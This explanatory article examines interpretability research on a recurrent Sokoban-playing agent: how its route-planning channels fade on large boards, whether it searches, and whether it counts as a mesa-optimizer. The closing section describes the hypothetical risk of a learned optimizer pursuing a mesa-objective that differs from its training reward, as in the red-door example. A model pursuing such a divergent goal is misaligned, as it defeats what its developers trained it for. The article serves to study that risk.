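Board size explains only part of the failure, because the network also failed most of the small levels. It solved 84% of the levels in a set made for children but none in several other sets, which the researchers also found difficult. In one of the easier sets, it solved 14 of the 19 levels larger than 10x10, so a large board alone doesn't make it fail. Extra thinking steps usually helped only a little, but the network needed 128 of them for one large level.

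### Why long routes fade

The network has trouble when a single route gets long. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues report that it solves a simple zig-zag level at sizes up to 15x15 but fails all larger versions. It also solves the 20x20 level from the backtracking experiment, but not versions enlarged to 30x30 or 40x40. On a 40x40 version, the activations in the box channels weaken as the route grows, and the route never gets further than 10 to 15 squares.

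The extension kernels cause this fading if each copy of a mark is weaker than the one before. Suppose a mark starts at 0.6 and passes from square to square with no other input. The table shows how quickly it can fade under the invented weights from the section on extension kernels (1.5 for the gates $i$ and $o$, and 2 for $j$).

| Squares from the first mark | Original weights | Weights multiplied by 1.2 |
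|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Increasing the weights by 20% makes the last mark more than five times as strong, because the gates multiply together and each loss carries over to the next square. In the real network, marks can build up again, so routes get much further. According to the team, the marks fade because boxes and targets are never very far apart on the 10x10 training boards, so training made the weights only as strong as those boards required.

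The team tried to correct this by applying a factor of 1.2 to the weights of all the kernels that carry hidden states into the gates. With this change, the network solved the zig-zag levels up to 25x25 and the backtracking level up to 40x40, but the activations faded again on much larger levels.

The paper's main text reports that a factor of 1.4 solves a 40x40 level, but the appendix gives the factor as 1.2. The appendix also shows 1.4 failing on the 40x40 backtracking level, where the plan gets stuck in a loop and the activations on other squares change chaotically. So 1.2 is probably correct, unless the main text refers to a different level.

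The loop suggests that larger factors fail because marks that no longer weaken from square to square can keep each other active around it indefinitely. The negative activation from a wall may then be too weak to erase them. The weights therefore need to be strong enough to spread marks along a long route without stopping the network from discarding a bad one.

According to the appendix, the change scaled up all the recurrent kernels, although the main text describes it as scaling up the path extension kernels. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the recurrent weights are too weak for long routes, but it doesn't show that the extension kernels alone are responsible. The signals that stop a route come partly from other channels, and they may need to grow along with the kernels that extend it.

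## Is this search, and what does the agent value?

Both teams conclude that their agent plans, but define planning differently. Whether the agent also searches depends on how many plans an agent must consider for it to count as search, and on what counts as evaluating a plan.

### Forming, evaluating and following plans

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the environment, like MuZero's. Bush and colleagues dropped this requirement because a model-free agent would fail it automatically.

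The agent clearly forms routes, and editing them changes what it does. The evidence that the agent evaluates routes is weaker, because it comes from selected examples in which a longer route may simply have replaced one that formed sooner.

The FAR.AI agent is a clearer case. When one of its routes runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back and removes the route. This is a kind of evaluation by predicted consequences, because the planned push would be impossible. But it tests only whether a route can work, not how good it is.

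Bush's definition also doesn't require the agent to compare alternatives. An agent that formed one route, found it blocked and repaired it would qualify.

### The stricter standard of 2024

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. They saw their probe experiments as conclusive evidence that the agent has a plan that causes its actions, but as "very little evidence" of search.

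The same paper says that the evidence as a whole, including the agent's behaviour, strongly suggests search, although it can't rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute. One such heuristic would need thinking time only to let information cross the board. As evidence against this, the team notes that pool-and-inject already carries information across the board quickly, and that the ResNet, which combines information from a much larger area in each pass, plays worse than the DRC. The team calls this evidence weak. That seems right, because pool-and-inject discards locations and the ResNet also differs from the DRC in having no memory.

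The team looked inside the network for several plans held at once, or for numbers it could use to choose between them. To look for such numbers, they trained probes to predict the network's value output, which is its estimate of the reward still to come.

| Input to the value probe | Share of variance explained, depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| Activations on the whole board | 97.7% to 99.7% |
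| Activations averaged over the board | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| Activations on a single square | 41.0% to 79.2% |

If the memory held separate values for rival plans, the single-square probe might give different values along different routes. The team looked for this pattern by eye and did not find it. The averaged probe's success suggests a simpler explanation, that the probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so this count almost determines the remaining reward.

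### Two routes at once

The 2025 paper found two alternative routes active at the same time, which the 2024 paper could not find. In the level with two equally good routes for one box, Taufeeque and colleagues saw both routes in the box channels at the second tick, and the network chose between them at the sixth.

The earlier probes were poorly suited to finding such a pair. Their training labels recorded what the agent eventually did, so a probe scored better if it left out routes the agent would reject. The direction probe was meant to assign one label to each square, which hides the conflict on the box's own square. The team also left the first five steps of each episode out of the training data, but the two routes in this level competed only during the first two steps. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence that the network holds one plan at a time.

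The later finding falls short of the 2024 standard for search. The two routes were equally good, so the choice between them can't show that the network picks the better one, and the network chose before the routes had stopped growing. Both routes were also for a single box, while a plan for a whole level must also specify the order of the boxes and where the agent walks between them. The network can represent alternative routes and choose between them, but nobody has shown that it compares complete plans by their outcomes.

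### The four parts of a search algorithm

The 2025 paper instead lists four components that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. The team says different parts of the network correspond to these components. The table compares the network with A*, the standard algorithm from the first section.

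| Component | A* | The FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| States | Complete positions of the boxes and the agent | Marks for single pushes and steps on single squares |
| Transition model | The result of every legal move | Kernels that shift a mark by one square, with separate signals for obstacles |
| Heuristic | Expands the position with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining | Extends all marks at once, more strongly in a straight line than around a turn |
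| Value function | The actual length of each finished path | Competition between activations on the same square |

The agent's computation differs from standard search most in its states. A complete position specifies where all four boxes and the agent are. Four identical boxes can be placed on an empty 8x8 board in 635,376 ways, leaving 60 squares for the agent, so there are about 38 million positions. A set of box channels with one mark for each square and direction has 256 entries.

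Working with these marks takes much less computation and lets the network plan routes for several boxes at once in a few ticks. But one set of marks cannot represent that a corridor is open only until another box enters it. The long-term channels add some information about timing, but nobody has shown that the agent uses it to avoid such conflicts.

### Do the path activations measure value?

In reinforcement learning, a Q function gives the return an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts as well as possible afterwards. Value iteration, which the VIN imitates, can compute this function by carrying information about reward back from the goal. The agent can then pick the action with the highest value.

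Taufeeque's team argues that the path channels work as "sort of a value function", a phrase from their slides on the same work. Each activation rates a push in one direction from one square. The extension kernels spread these ratings from targets and obstacles, and competition between directions picks the strongest.

The comparison fails most clearly on the cost of steps. Suppose that a level has one box, that the agent can push it to the target in 7 or 13 moves, and that it never has to walk between pushes. The agent gets 11 for the last push (1 for the box and 10 for finishing), and each move costs 0.1. With the discount factor of 0.97, the return for a route of $n$ moves is

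$$G(n) = 11 \times 0.97^{\,n-1} - 0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.97^{\,n}}{1 - 0.97}$$

which gives about 8.5 for the short route and 6.5 for the long one. A Q function would therefore rate the first push of the short route higher. According to the team, the path activations contain no such penalty for length.

On very large boards, activations fade as a route gets longer, which makes the network lose the route altogether. This fading is therefore better understood as a failure of the kernels than as a penalty on longer routes, though it looks a bit like discounting.

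There are two further differences from a Q function. The competition favours some directions over others for no good reason, as when down won the tie with right. Routes also grow forward from boxes, and a mark that has spread only from a box contains no information about whether a reward lies ahead. The team describes the kernels as carrying reward information both forward and backward, but only the backward part resembles a Q function.

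The network's value output does seem to take length into account, and the team again suggests that it counts active squares. But this output does not feed back into the memory layers, so it can't affect which route the agent takes during play, even if it estimates the routes' lengths correctly.

The 2024 example is consistent with this. The agent walked three steps to the right, then turned back and took a path to the left that had been equally good at the start. By then, the right path was six moves shorter than turning back, a difference of 0.6 in reward even without discounting. The agent turned just after a chain of decoded agent moves had connected to the box, so it may have followed the first complete path it found rather than the shorter one.

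### Making the agent choose the longer route

The team tested more directly whether the network prefers short routes for boxes. They built a level in which a box can reach the target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right. They then wrote most of both routes into the network's starting memory and let the network complete them.

| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route chosen |
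|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

In the first case, both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation and suppressed the other. In the second, the network chose the shorter route, which had less left to build. The team concludes that the network values a valid plan that is close to completion over a short one.

The first result is good evidence that total length doesn't determine the choice, at least in this level. The second is less informative because the winning route was both shorter and closer to completion. A better test would leave three squares missing from the short route and two from the long one. If the team is right, the long route should win again.

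It is also unclear why the longer route won when both routes had two squares missing. The team attributes this to the linear extension kernels, so the shape of the last stretch may have mattered. Swapping the shapes of the two endings would test this. The starting memory was also artificial, since the network would not normally have built 11 squares of one route by the time it had built 5 of the other.

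This last point explains why the agent usually takes short routes anyway. In the toy corridor from an earlier section, each end of a route gains one square per extension. Starting with one mark at each end, a 7-square route needs three extensions and a 13-square route needs six. The short route connects first and can suppress the long one before the long one connects. The network doesn't need to store the lengths, because longer routes take longer to build.

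Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, finds shortest paths in a similar way. It explores every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It doesn't need to compare the lengths of finished paths, because the first one it finds is among the shortest. The network's version is less reliable because turns start out weaker than straight continuations, so a long route with few corners could beat a shorter one with many. This would sometimes be sensible, since the agent usually has to walk around the box at a corner, but the network would not have calculated those extra moves.

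### Choices the account does not explain

Knowing how the network selects a single route is not enough to explain a whole solution, such as one in which the agent switches between boxes to walk less. An algorithm that compared complete plans could find such an order of pushes by counting the steps in each plan, but nobody has found where the network compares the total walking distance of different orders.

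The 2024 probes could decode the next box fairly well, but editing that label rarely changed the agent's choice. The probes therefore seem to detect either a result of the decision or only a small part of its cause. The channels the team could not label may be involved in the decision.

The longer-route test suggests one possible reason why irrelevant details, such as moving the agent by one square, can change the chosen route. In that test, one extra missing square was enough to reverse the choice. The encoder starts routes at the agent as well as at boxes and targets, so moving the agent could give one route a similar head start. This is a guess and wouldn't explain every case, but a network that chooses by a race between routes should be more sensitive to such details than one that compares their lengths.

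### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

Whether the agent searches matters to AI safety researchers because of an idea that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that earn more reward. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, they call it a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective a mesa-objective.

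The concern is that the mesa-objective may differ from the training objective. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would behave the same way in either case until it met a blue door.

The definition depends on what happens inside a system, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways to do so. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger acknowledged that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned other approaches. One is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals when this helps to predict its behaviour. The Sokoban agent would easily pass that test, but Hubinger and colleagues chose the stricter definition.

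In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have shown that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They contrast their agent with transformers that, according to Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, perform linear regression on the examples in their input. Those transformers may have learned to optimize, but they are not agents pursuing a goal. The Sokoban agent acts over many steps, and the team identified its plans and something like a value function. In the abstract, they more cautiously call the algorithm "planning-like".

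There is a good case that the network has learned to search. Training produced the planning mechanism without anyone building it in, and the network forms candidate routes, discards some and selects others. A bottle cap, by contrast, keeps water in without choosing among options. Each kernel follows a simple local rule, but that matters little because any search program consists of simple steps. The network also doesn't store a path length, but search can work without one, as breadth-first search does.

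The main difficulty is identifying an explicit objective. Breadth-first search has a separate test for whether a position is the goal, and a programmer can replace this test without changing the rest of the program. In the Sokoban agent, the nearest equivalent is the kernels that respond to targets. These kernels start routes and help to stop them, but they don't score complete plans. The agent's preference between valid routes is spread across the strengths of the extension kernels and the competition between directions.

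An earlier maze network appeared to find paths using local rules, without comparing plans. The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes this work, done at FAR.AI in February 2023, which led to the Sokoban research. The network had trained on 9x9 mazes with exactly one path between any two points. On a 33x33 maze, it appeared to mark the start and goal as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spread these marks along the corridors. At a junction, it waited until all but one of the branches had been filled, then continued with a positive mark if one of them was positive and a negative mark otherwise. Eventually, only the path from start to goal was positive.

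The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of possible goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable systems. Even "technically" seems generous under the 2019 definition, because the network eliminates squares without ever scoring a path. The Sokoban agent uses similar positive and negative marks, but it also chooses between routes that both work. This makes the agent a borderline case. It is a mesa-optimizer if kernels that respond to targets are enough of an explicit objective, but not if the network has to score whole plans.

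The evidence that the agent's objective differs from the training reward is weaker still. The team argues that there is a harmless difference, because the path activations ignore the penalty for each step. But a network trained to save steps could also use the order in which routes connect as an easily computed approximation to their length. That approximation would sometimes fail even if the network had no different goal, just as a chess program that searches only a few moves ahead makes mistakes while still playing to win.

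To show that the agent has a different goal, researchers would need a case like the blue door, an unfamiliar level in which the agent skilfully achieves something other than what the reward was for. In its known failures on large boards, the routes fade and the agent doesn't solve the level, so these are not examples of a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues also note that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Even if researchers agreed that the Sokoban agent searches, they would still have to test its goals on unfamiliar levels separately.
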